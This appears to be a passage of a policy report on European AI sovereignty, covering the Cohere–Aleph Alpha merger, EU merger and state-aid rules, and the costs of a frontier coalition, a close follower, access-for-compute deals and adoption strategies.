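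Canada's government is investing C$1.6 billion in stages that depend largely on jobs and revenue. In return, Cohere has promised to stay headquartered in Canada, create more than 1,000 jobs there and invest C$1.7 billion in Canadian computing infrastructure by 2030.

Germany is paying €1 for a symbolic stake in Cohere that comes with special rights, including commitments to protect jobs, research and investment in Germany. The digital ministry is also considering buying a larger stake. According to a Spiegel report relayed in the dts news agency's *Bund prüft größere Beteiligung an KI-Anbieter Cohere* (2026), the money could come from a secret €4 billion line in the 2027 budget, which earlier reports had linked to the uranium company Urenco.

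Both governments have bargained for jobs and investment at home. If Cohere can afford only one new data centre, only one country will get it. The published German commitments also don't include a guaranteed right to use Cohere's models, which a ministry would need in an emergency.

### One company's failure or a general one

Aleph Alpha shows what happens to a developer without enough funding. Unlike Mistral, it didn't have enough equity to pay for research before it found customers, and it couldn't raise several larger rounds.

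The merger casts some doubt on the idea that Germany had no money for AI. Schwarz alone has promised the combined company more than four times the total venture funding Aleph Alpha raised. It apparently wasn't willing to commit that much to a developer with hardly any recurring revenue, but it was willing to do so for one with $240 million a year, the figure Cohere reported for 2025.

Some of the reasons for Aleph Alpha's retreat were specific to the company. It was unusually dependent on Schwarz, a shareholder that had also promised to be a customer and will now supply computing power through its cloud business. It was also slow to find paying users. Better management or a better early model might have attracted the investors it lacked. Its retreat is therefore weak evidence that Europe could never support two general-purpose developers, though it shows that a large announcement and strong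 political support aren't enough to sustain one.

### DeepMind and Silo AI

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for between $500 million and $650 million, according to press reports at the time. DeepMind had hardly any revenue and needed a lot of computing power. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis has said he was spending too much time raising money and that Google's resources would let him get on with the research.

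After Google bought DeepMind, the company's headquarters and many of its researchers stayed in London. Some of DeepMind's researchers later started or joined other European developers. Arthur Mensch, for example, left to found Mistral, and David Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence.

DeepMind's founders reportedly obtained promises of an ethics board and a ban on military use when they sold the company to Google. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had failed in a long attempt to win more independence from Google, and in 2025 Google removed a pledge not to build weapons from its AI principles. Germany faces a similar risk because it is relying on promises from Cohere that may have to survive changes of management, strategy and ownership.

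The American chip maker AMD bought Silo AI of Helsinki in August 2024 for about $665 million in cash. Silo had around 300 employees and had trained open models for Nordic and other European languages on Finland's LUMI supercomputer, which uses AMD chips. AMD wanted engineers who could help customers build AI on its hardware, while Silo's chief executive, Peter Sarlin, wanted a larger company to back its work.

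The team stayed in Finland, and anyone can still download the models Silo had published. Sarlin has since backed NestAI, a Finnish company that raised €100 million in 2025 from investors including Nokia and the state investor Tesi. A sale can therefore return people and money to the local industry. But AMD now decides what Silo's engineers work on, and a chip maker has little reason to pay for a European rival to OpenAI.

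### OVHcloud's plan to train models

OVHcloud plans to train its own models. Unlike most start-ups entering the market, it already has data centres, business customers and steady revenue, but it lacks a record of training large models and a team that has done it before. Its founders, the Klaba family, hold most of the shares, so no foreign company could buy control without their agreement.

OVHcloud's finances limit how much it can spend on frontier AI. It had revenue of about €1.1 billion in the year to August 2025 and spent roughly a third of that, around €350 million, on equipment and buildings, mostly to serve ordinary cloud customers. Even that whole amount would be only about a third of Mistral's planned research spending in 2026.

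If OVHcloud diverted a tenth of this sum, or €35 million, to research compute, and final training runs took the same share of that spending as at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, it could spend €3 million to €8 million on a final run. That could pay for a respectable small model but not a rival to Mistral Large 4. These figures illustrate scale and are not OVHcloud's actual training budget. The company could save money by starting from another developer's open-weight model.

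A small model might still be worthwhile for OVHcloud because it could attract customers who then rent its servers. This also makes the company an uncertain supplier of models, since it would have little reason to train a successor if customers were just as willing to rent servers to run a free Chinese model.

### What makes a developer European

People call a company "European" if it has European owners, has its headquarters in Europe, or must obey European law. These often don't go together, and none of them guarantees that a customer can keep using the company's models.

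| Developer | Owners | Headquarters | Can customers hold a copy of the main models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet (US) | London | No |
| Silo AI | AMD (US) | Helsinki | Yes, for the models it had published |
| Mistral AI | Founders, with European and foreign investors | Paris | Yes, for Large 4 |
| Cohere, after the merger | Canadian, German and other investors | Toronto and Berlin | Yes, for many of its models |

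Where a company is headquartered affects jobs and taxes, and usually which government can give it orders. But a parent company can overrule a subsidiary wherever the subsidiary is based. If the US government ordered Google to withdraw its best model from Europe, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026, DeepMind's London headquarters would not protect British users' access.

Ownership matters when it brings control. A shareholder with most of the votes can replace the management, move the research abroad or sell the company. Mistral's foreign investors hold minority stakes, so they can't do that by themselves. But European shareholders can't protect a company from an order it is legally bound to obey.

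American export controls can apply to developers that are neither American-owned nor based in the United States. In January 2025 the American government issued a rule that would have restricted exports of the weights, or trained parameters, of closed models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some models trained abroad with American chips. The rule exempted open-weight models because restricting weights that anyone can already download would achieve little. The government withdrew the rule before it took effect, but a similar one could apply to a European-owned developer in Paris that trains on Nvidia hardware.

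Control of the weights matters most for a model that already exists. A ministry with its own copy, a licence to use it and enough chips to run it can keep using the model if the developer goes bankrupt, changes hands or receives an order from abroad. It needs to check the licence first, because some developers let people download a model but not use it commercially. If the model is closed, a government could ask the developer to leave a copy with a trusted third party, which would release it if the service stopped.

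Even with a copy of a current model, the government depends on a developer to build the next generation. That developer must still be able to raise money and buy chips, and it must be one that no hostile government can order to stop. Germany's €1 stake would be more useful if its special rights covered copies of future models as well as jobs.

### When the EU can stop a merger

European developers could try to gain scale by buying each other. Large deals would need approval from the European Commission, which can block mergers that would significantly impede effective competition in the EU. Over the last ten years, it approved more than 99% of the mergers it ruled on, about 95% of them without conditions, according to its *Commission opens consultation on draft of new Merger Guidelines* (2026). These figures leave out deals that companies never attempted because they expected a refusal, so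 they understate the effect of the rules.

Most European AI developers are too small for the Commission to review their mergers. Its main test requires combined worldwide sales above €5 billion and EU sales of at least €250 million at each of two companies. A second test starts at €2.5 billion in worldwide sales. Mistral and DeepL, for instance, would have combined sales far below either worldwide threshold. National authorities could still review such a deal. Germany can examine some purchases worth more than €400 million even when the company being bought has little revenue.

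For mergers it does examine, the Commission begins with market shares. It also uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all the companies' percentage shares. If companies with shares a and b merge, the index rises by

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

A merger between two European developers with 2% and 1% of a worldwide market would raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, by only 4 points. If governments reserved their AI contracts for European suppliers, and the same two companies had 60% and 20% of those contracts, their merger would raise the index by 2,400 points and leave one company with 80% of the market. Under the 2004 guidelines, the European Commission is unlikely to be concerned about a rise of less than 150 points in a highly concentrated market.

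So a European preference in public purchasing would make it harder to justify a European merger.

### The argument about European champions

The European Commission published draft merger guidelines on 30 April 2026 to replace those it has used since 2004 and 2008. It was due to adopt the final version in the week after 5 December, according to The Business Times' *Europe rewrites merger playbook in bid to rival US, China*. The guidelines explain how officials judge mergers but don't change the legal test.

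Supporters of larger companies often cite the Commission's 2019 veto of a merger between the train makers Siemens and Alstom, which wanted to compete with China's CRRC. They argue that in industries that need heavy investment, preserving two European companies is pointless if neither can compete abroad. The argument is stronger for AI than for trains, because splitting a budget between AI developers greatly weakens each one and customers already have several foreign suppliers.

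The draft partly accepts this. *Europe's new draft merger guidelines* (2026), by the law firm De Brauw, explains that companies could present a "theory of benefit" from the start, instead of waiting until officials had found a possible harm. Benefits could include more innovation or investment that takes years to appear. According to Chambers and Partners' *Draft merger guidelines out*, officials would also look more favourably on mergers that allow research "of otherwise unfeasible magnitude" or secure critical inputs. A frontier training run could count as such research, and a large order for chips perhaps as a critical input.

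The companies would still have to prove that the benefits were real, would reach customers and depended on the merger. The last condition could be hard for AI developers to meet, because two of them might be able to train a large model by sharing a computing centre instead of merging.

The Commission responds to the champions argument by distinguishing size from market power. A large company has to keep improving as long as it faces strong rivals. If it buys those rivals, it can raise prices or cut research. Under the draft, the more market power a merger creates, the less likely its benefits are to outweigh the harm.

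A study for the Commission, published in September 2026, gives this reply some support. The consultancy Oxera and a group of academics examined almost 4,000 mergers that the Commission had approved since 1990. Over the five years after a merger, patents weighted by citations fell by around 18% at the merging companies and their competitors, while markups and profits rose by about 3% to 5%, as Barbini and Renié (2026) report in *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation*. They work for BEUC, a consumer organisation that favours strict merger control, but the study itself concluded that enforcement had probably not been too strict.

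These results are averages across many industries, and they are a good reason to reject the claim that mergers generally lead to more innovation. But patents capture little of what AI developers do, and the averages don't rule out a benefit in the unusual case of two companies that are each too poor to compete.

Tommaso Valletti, the European Commission's former chief competition economist, expects consultants to send officials "endless submissions" arguing for the benefits of their clients' mergers. Forecasts of what an AI developer might invent with a larger budget would be especially hard to check.

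The rules on purchases by technology giants matter more for the number of European developers. The draft includes an "Innovation Shield", under which officials would assume that a deal doesn't harm innovation if the companies' research hardly overlapped. The shield wouldn't cover the purchase of an emerging rival if the buyer is dominant, is the largest company in the market or, like Google, is a "gatekeeper" under EU digital law. In September 2026, an EU court confirmed that the Commission can block a purchase that would entrench a company's dominance, even if it adds less than 1% to that company's market share, according to The National Law Review's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026). Google would probably find it harder to buy a company like DeepMind today, provided some authority had the power to review the deal.

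### Screening foreign buyers

Governments screen foreign investment separately from merger control because a merger that doesn't harm competition can still give a foreign owner control of a sensitive technology. In the EU, each member state decides whether to block a purchase or attach conditions, on grounds such as national security. The Commission and other member states can only comment. Britain had no comparable system when Google bought DeepMind, but since 2022 its law has required buyers to notify the government of acquisitions in some sectors, including AI.

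From 17 January 2028, revised EU rules will require every member state to screen investments in certain sensitive areas, including some AI technology. The present system handles a record number of notifications, though governments rarely block a deal outright.

Governments can use foreign investment screening to block a takeover, but the company then has to find the buyer's money elsewhere. If Germany had stopped Cohere from taking over Aleph Alpha, Aleph Alpha would still have been a company of 200 employees with no way to pay for a frontier model. Blocking sales could also make investors more reluctant to fund new European developers, because selling to a large American company is one of the main ways investors get their money back.

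Governments also may not use screening to favour their own companies over buyers from elsewhere in the EU. The draft guidelines repeat that such investors may be excluded only for genuine public-interest reasons. But politicians can resist takeovers in other ways. When the Italian bank UniCredit pursued Germany's Commerzbank, it won unconditional approval from the Commission but still met sustained opposition from the German government. A French purchase of a German AI developer, or the reverse, could meet similar opposition.

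### How far a government can back one company

EU countries generally can't subsidise a particular company if doing so would distort competition and affect trade between them, unless the aid fits an exemption or the Commission approves it. Norway follows nearly the same rules through the European Economic Area, while Britain and Switzerland have their own arrangements.

The exemption for research is generous to a small developer but not to a large one. Under the version that runs to the end of 2026, a country can give a company up to €35 million for an industrial research project without asking the Commission for approval, or €25 million if the work is closer to a finished product. The aid is also limited to a basic 50% and 25% of the project's cost, respectively. €35 million would cover a final training run the size of Mistral Large 4's, but little of the research behind it.

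Larger grants need approval, and the EU has a route for important projects of common European interest, which governments have used for batteries and microchips. These projects normally involve at least four member states and must benefit companies other than the recipients. These conditions suit a shared research programme better than a grant to one national champion.

Buying shares is simpler than giving a subsidy, because EU law doesn't treat a government's investment as aid if a private investor would accept the same terms. Investing beside private funds at the same price is strong evidence that the terms meet this test. Germany could buy a larger stake in Cohere this way.

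After a bad generation of models, private investors may refuse to put in more money, and a government can then no longer claim to be investing as they would. If the developer has also lost more than half the capital its shareholders provided, EU law may class it as a company in difficulty and bar it from most ordinary research aid. The Commission can approve a rescue, but normally only once in ten years. These limits are another reason for a government to agree on later payments in advance.

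## Building at the frontier, following behind it or buying access

Before a government commits to funding a developer for years, it has to decide what the money is for. Some European policymakers and researchers want to match the best American models, and some would settle for a European model a few months behind. Others would rather use foreign models and focus on securing access to them or building applications. Their plans range in cost from tens of billions of euros to more than a trillion, mainly because they expect different things from AI and from the US government.

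### A frontier developer owned by several countries

Leicht published his plan in June 2026, days after the US government restricted Claude Fable 5. He assumes that the best models give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and that no ally can count on America to share them. If both are true, a country needs its own frontier model almost regardless of cost. Leicht usually recommends access deals with American developers instead. He offers the plan as either a blueprint or a reductio ad absurdum, and predicts that no government will try it.

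His $500 billion over four years breaks down as follows:

| Item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Measures to keep public support | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying parts of existing developers | 25 |
| Renting compute until the new sites open | 25 |
| Electricity and grid connections | 13 |
| Use of foreign AI agents for programming | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

The compute budget assumes 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity, which would cost $190 billion to $230 billion at Epoch AI's average price. Leicht adds a premium because a new developer would be inexperienced and would have to buy in a tight market. The total is similar to what a leading developer spends. Anthropic, for example, has committed to roughly $450 billion of purchases before 2031.

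The staff budget includes about $40 billion for some 3,000 technical employees, or $3.3 million each per year. Leicht thinks the developer would have to pay in cash what American rivals pay in shares. The $80 billion for public support would fund cheaper electricity for industry, payments to regions that host data centres and similar measures, which he describes as effectively bribes.

Leicht argues that no single country could carry out the plan, partly because none could afford it. Affordability is the weaker reason, because Leicht himself compares the total cost to debt packages that Germany has taken on. The plan would cost about €107 billion a year, which is more than half of the EU's annual budget but only about 0.6% of its GDP.

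American pressure is a better reason to form a coalition, because Washington could threaten a single country's trade or military protection, while a large bloc could hold out for longer. Leicht builds the coalition around the EU, Canada and Australia because he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea, which depend on American security guarantees, would join reliably. The US government could also encourage members to leave by offering them new data centres and exemptions from export controls. Members would therefore have to hand over most of their money at the start, with no way to take it back.

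The plan's main weakness is its supply of chips, which would come from America. A government that restricts exports of models would probably not let the same countries buy millions of chips to build a rival. Leicht's answer is to threaten to withhold ASML's most advanced chip-making machines and other supplies, so that Nvidia would lobby Washington to keep allowing chip sales. He calls this a highly risky bet, since it would use up the coalition's best bargaining tool. The threat would also work slowly, because chip factories could keep using their existing machines for as long as they could maintain them.

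Leicht thinks a frontier model might be released about two years after the developer's launch and would help for only about three months. The developer would then need a successor, so staying at the frontier would cost more than the $500 billion spent to reach it. He expects governments to keep subsidising the developer and perhaps to push their own companies to buy from it.

### A developer that stays some months behind

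In an October 2026 column in *Le Monde*, Arthur Mensch argued against the advice that Europe should treat AI like the internet, letting America and China pay for the models while Europe earns money from applications. ITPro reports his argument that nobody owned the internet's protocols, whereas the owner of a closed model decides what any application built on it can do. He expects Europeans to pay trillions of euros in licence fees. He gives no calculation, but the figure is plausible over a decade or more if AI spending approaches the €265 billion a year that European companies reportedly spend on American cloud services and software.

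His argument is much weaker when applied to open-weight models. To defend training models in Europe, he also has to show that foreign developers will stop publishing good open-weight models.

Helmholtz's *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own open frontier models* gives another reason to keep training frontier models. It argues that only people who have built such models understand them in detail, and that they see new uses first. Helmholtz is a German research organisation and could expect funding for this work. A developer following behind the frontier would still gain much of the same knowledge, even if a little later.

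Mensch is aiming for computing power comparable to that of the Chinese developers, a far cheaper goal than Leicht's. Mistral is spending €1 billion on research and development this year, and just to keep its present position, it would have to increase that budget as fast as training costs rise. Published estimates put that growth at a factor of 2.4 or 3.5 a year, which would require €23 billion or €60 billion over four years. If costs grew only 1.7-fold a year, Mistral would need about €10.5 billion. Staying exactly one year behind OpenAI would take €100 billion to €180 billion, starting from what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025.

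Leicht objects that a follower would be of little use to Europe whether or not Washington allows exports of the best models. If it does, Europeans can simply buy the better model. If it keeps the best models secret, a follower can't study or copy them, and a second-best model won't make up for the lack of access. He also expects secret models to speed up their owners' research, so that followers fall further behind.

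In practice the choice is less stark, because a loss of access can be temporary. In June 2026, customers lost access for 19 days to models they had been using. A follower could have learned from those models before and after the interruption, and its own customers would have kept working in the meantime. Leicht accepts that followers weaken American leverage and let companies train on confidential data, and he would encourage them through ordinary economic policy. He objects to spending public money on a follower as if it were a substitute for the frontier.

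### Access in return for hosting compute

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as essential. Europe could build its own models or secure access to foreign ones, and the paper concentrates on the second option because a European frontier project would be extremely expensive. The paper's authors include the economists Monika Schnitzer and Philippe Aghion and the former EU competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager.

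Under a proposal reported by Tech.eu, Europe would commit €100 billion of public money and attract another €1.5 trillion from private investors. This would raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity from 5% to 15% by 2030. Each public euro would have to attract 15 private ones, compared with two in the EU's gigafactory plan and up to six in its proposed equity fund.

The strategy also calls for an alliance of willing member states that would use Europe's strengths in the chip supply chain, above all ASML. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* that Europe would have to triple its share while the world total keeps growing.

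*Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario from June 2026, makes a similar recommendation. In the story, Europe fails to act, Washington cuts off European access in 2029, and by 2031 Europe has almost no say over its own future. The real order came within days of publication, which made the story famous. The scenario's *About* page (2026) describes it as plausible rather than a prediction and says the authors took no money from the AI industry. They worked in a personal capacity, but one is a venture investor and another is a researcher at Google DeepMind.

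To hold 15% of the world's AI capacity in 2031, Europe would need 55 gigawatts, up from about 2 today, according to the technology-policy researcher Frederike Kaltheuner. That figure is based on a forecast that the world total will grow about tenfold. Running constantly, 55 gigawatts would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than Germany consumed in 2024. Keeping Europe's present 5% share would require about 18 gigawatts, nine times what it has now.

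The €1.5 trillion in the September strategy is at least consistent with this, because it would pay for about 45 gigawatts at Epoch AI's average of roughly €33 billion per gigawatt.

Most of the new sites would probably belong to American companies and run American models. Maximilian Negele, a co-author of *Europe 2031*, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* that he would welcome data centres from anyone, but that European companies aren't building enough. He explained that the purpose is to give governments a way to respond if Washington restricted access to models. A government with many American-owned chips on its soil could threaten to shut those chips down.

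Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* illustrates the leverage gained by hosting compute with a continent that hosts half of the world's total, which nobody would want to provoke, but Europe would host 15%. Closing those data centres would also cut off the European customers they serve, so a threat to close them would be most believable when Europe had already lost access and had little left to lose.

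Kaltheuner doubts that guarantees would hold even then. In the scenario, American officials halve Europe's compute allocation because computing power is scarce, and no agreement stops them. She also expects American cloud companies to demand tax breaks, looser environmental rules and guaranteed electricity. Canada, Japan and the other countries that are supposed to bargain alongside Europe would compete with it for the same chips. Policy researcher Zach Meyers warned in The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* that spending public money in partnership with American companies would give Europe "a false sense of security".

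Leicht believes that American officials were thinking about cybersecurity at home when they issued the June order and did not seriously consider its effect on allies. Hosting compute can deter a government that weighs the consequences abroad, but it does little to stop one that acts in a hurry for domestic reasons.

The Commission's envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, nevertheless included the 15% target in a plan he presented on 30 November 2026, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are un nou plan de acțiune pentru a alimenta economia europeană*. The plan also includes measures to speed up the use of AI in health care, farming, manufacturing and other sectors. The Commission is studying his proposals.

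### Using AI instead of building it

Economists at Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, have argued for years that Europe can prosper without frontier models. Martens (2024), in *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?*, expected most of the productivity gains to come from smaller models that companies adapt to particular tasks. He also thought a frontier developer needs large cloud companies, investors and established products to sell its models through. In his view, public money might replace the investors but could not create the products.

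His cost estimates are less convincing than this argument. He priced the 600,000 Nvidia chips in Meta's largest planned system at $18 billion, then multiplied that by nine, the number of the EU's public supercomputers, to get $162 billion a year. This assumes that Europe would need nine such systems and that chips lose all their value within a year. At the 28% annual loss that Cottier and colleagues used, the yearly cost would be about $45 billion. Older chips have since lost value more slowly than under either assumption.

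Martens also estimated how large an economy would have to be to pay for €1 trillion of AI investment a year. He assumed that AI raises productivity by 3% in the 90% of the economy outside the digital sector, and that AI companies keep half of the gain:

affordable investment = GDP × 0.9 × 0.03 × 0.5

An investment of €1 trillion then requires a GDP of about €74 trillion (Martens gives €72 trillion), roughly that of all the advanced economies together. But by the same formula, the EU, with a GDP of about €18 trillion, could invest around €240 billion a year, more than twice the annual cost of Leicht's plan. So the formula doesn't rule out a European frontier developer, but European companies would have to collect half of the gains from AI across the whole EU economy, which would require displacing most of their American competitors.

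Bruegel's *Europe’s artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026) repeats the case for adoption. It predicts that any lead at the frontier will be temporary, because computing becomes more efficient and rivals can copy a model by training on its output. It recommends limiting public investment in computing to what the European economy needs to get through a disruption, but doesn't say how much that is. One gigawatt of computing capacity would cost about €33 billion, so even this cautious approach could be expensive.

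Other researchers reached similar conclusions in the spring of 2026. Calcara (2026) sees profits moving from frontier models to applications and recommends securing the most important inputs instead of reproducing the whole industry. Revoltella, Weiss and Wolski (2026), economists at the European Investment Bank, find that the EU has been catching up in digital infrastructure but still relies on imported technology.

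The June cut-off undermines a main claim of the article Bruegel published four months earlier, that a developer's nationality matters less than the rules it obeys. The EU can fine an American company for breaking European law, but it can't make that company ignore an order from its own government. Martens had allowed for this in 2024, when he wrote that if the transatlantic market broke up, Europe would need some frontier capacity of its own and would have to subsidize most of the cost to be independent.

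Building only applications also leaves companies exposed to their suppliers in normal times. Lovable, Kaltheuner's example in her debate with Negele, relies on Anthropic's models and mainly on Google's cloud, and both suppliers want to sell to the same customers. Adoption may also offer less room for rapid gains. Ursula von der Leyen told French employers in August that European companies were already adopting AI about as fast as American ones, according to The National's *'Don't be a spectator'* (2026).

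### The strategies compared

| Strategy | Public capital | Private capital | General-purpose developers in Europe | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier coalition | Most of $500 billion over four years | Little until the developer succeeds | One, shared with other countries | An American ban on chip exports, or members leaving |
| Close follower | Orders, loans and some equity | Most of €23–60 billion over four years | One, or two if costs grow slowly | Cheaper Chinese models, or costs that outgrow revenue |
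| Access for compute | €100 billion | €1.5 trillion | None required | An American cut-off despite the deal, or too little electricity |
| Adoption | Support for users and a compute reserve, with no published total | Mainly users' own spending and smaller venture funds | None, but many specialised developers | A long cut-off, or suppliers that take most of the profit |

The €23–60 billion is extrapolated from Mistral's budget, while the other amounts come directly from the sources. Investors would expect to earn back the €1.5 trillion by renting out data centres, even though it looks like the least affordable amount. Leicht's $500 billion would come mostly from taxpayers, who might get nothing back.

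The strategies share supporters. Leicht helped to lead the research for *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, and Martens was a special adviser, though neither necessarily endorses all of it. Adoption is compatible with everything else in the table, and a follower could rent some of the compute that an access deal brings to Europe. The frontier coalition and the access deal are harder to combine, because both depend on ASML. Europe can't threaten to withhold ASML's machines to get chips for a rival developer while promising to supply them in return for access to American models.

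The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends starting with measures that would help however AI develops. They include a more unified European capital market, government salaries that can attract AI experts, and special zones where companies can quickly get permits for data centres. These would make any of the strategies easier, but none would produce a frontier model.

### What a few months' lead is worth

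Bruegel's paper predicts that followers will catch up quickly. *Build AI, Don't Block Access* (Barczentewicz, 2026) states that the gap between frontier models and the next best is widening. Kaltheuner cites Epoch AI estimates that the lag fell from one or two years in 2023–24 to three or four months in 2026.

These claims can all be true, because the same lag in months can mean a small or large gap in ability, depending on how fast models improve. Suppose the length of task that models can handle doubles every year. A developer four months behind then handles tasks about 80% as long as the leader's. If the length doubles every four months, the same lag leaves it at 50%. Europe's gap is also larger than these averages suggest, because the closest followers are American or Chinese.

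The economic value of the difference depends on the work. For an engineer who costs €60 an hour, a model that costs €3 more per task pays for itself if it saves three minutes. For a company that sorts millions of routine emails, €3 per task would be far too expensive. Kaltheuner adds that test scores don't directly measure economic value, and that companies often take years to reorganise around a new technology. A company that needs two years to change how it works loses little by starting with a model that is four months old.

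Customers' spending is better evidence than test scores, and it supports building at the frontier. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in a year, even though customers could have downloaded cheaper models. Its prospectus showed that paying customers more than covered the cost of serving them. This is evidence against Kaltheuner's suggestion in July, which was reasonable before the prospectus appeared, that subsidised prices encourage people to use the largest models for everything.

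Leicht and *Europe 2031* both expect the leading developers to widen their lead as AI speeds up AI research. Kaltheuner calls this a bet against the recent trend. The bet isn't far-fetched, since AI already writes most of the software at those developers, but how far others lagged in the past can't show whether it is right.

### How reliable foreign access is

The evidence on access consists mostly of one 19-day interruption. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) treats it as a sign of long-running structural trends. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, warned in August of a "kill switch" that foreign powers could use to coerce or punish Europe. Negele thinks the order combined a real security concern with a wish to teach Anthropic a lesson, which would make it a poor guide to how Washington treats Europe.

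The episode shows that the American government is able and willing to act without warning, but not that a long cut-off is likely. American developers earn a lot abroad and would lobby against one, as they presumably did in June. Experts the EU's AI Office consulted recommended preparing anyway. According to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*, they advised assessing Europe's leverage, including its market size and industry, and working with partners that face the same constraints.

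### Whether open-weight models stay available

In *Europe 2031*, the United States and China both ban open-weight models, which removes Europe's cheapest alternative. Kaltheuner thinks a Chinese ban is unlikely because free models are one of China's best ways to gain influence abroad. Negele replied in July that China had begun to restrict some of them. In December von der Leyen also spoke of both countries restricting access to leading technologies, according to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*. Chinese developers were still publishing strong models that autumn, so any restrictions were partial.

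After a ban, copies people had already downloaded would become outdated. A European developer following behind the frontier would become much more valuable. It would also be harder to run, because it could no longer learn from new Chinese designs.

A rough calculation shows how much the case for a frontier project depends on these disagreements. Suppose frontier models eventually raise the EU's GDP by 2%, or €360 billion a year. An interruption of 19 days each year would cost about €19 billion, far less than the €107 billion a year for Leicht's plan. A permanent cut-off would cost much more, unless open-weight models preserved part of the benefit:

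| Share of the benefit that open-weight models preserve | Yearly loss from a permanent cut-off | Chance of a cut-off at which Leicht's plan breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| None | €360 billion | 30% |
| Half | €180 billion | 60% |
| 80% | €72 billion | Never |

The 2% is an assumption, and a larger gain would lower the break-even points in proportion. The calculation leaves out military uses, which are one of Leicht's main reasons for building. It also assumes that the EU pays the full cost and that the project is certain to succeed. With an even chance of success, the break-even points would double, and the plan would pay for itself only if a permanent cut-off was more likely than not and open-weight models preserved very little.
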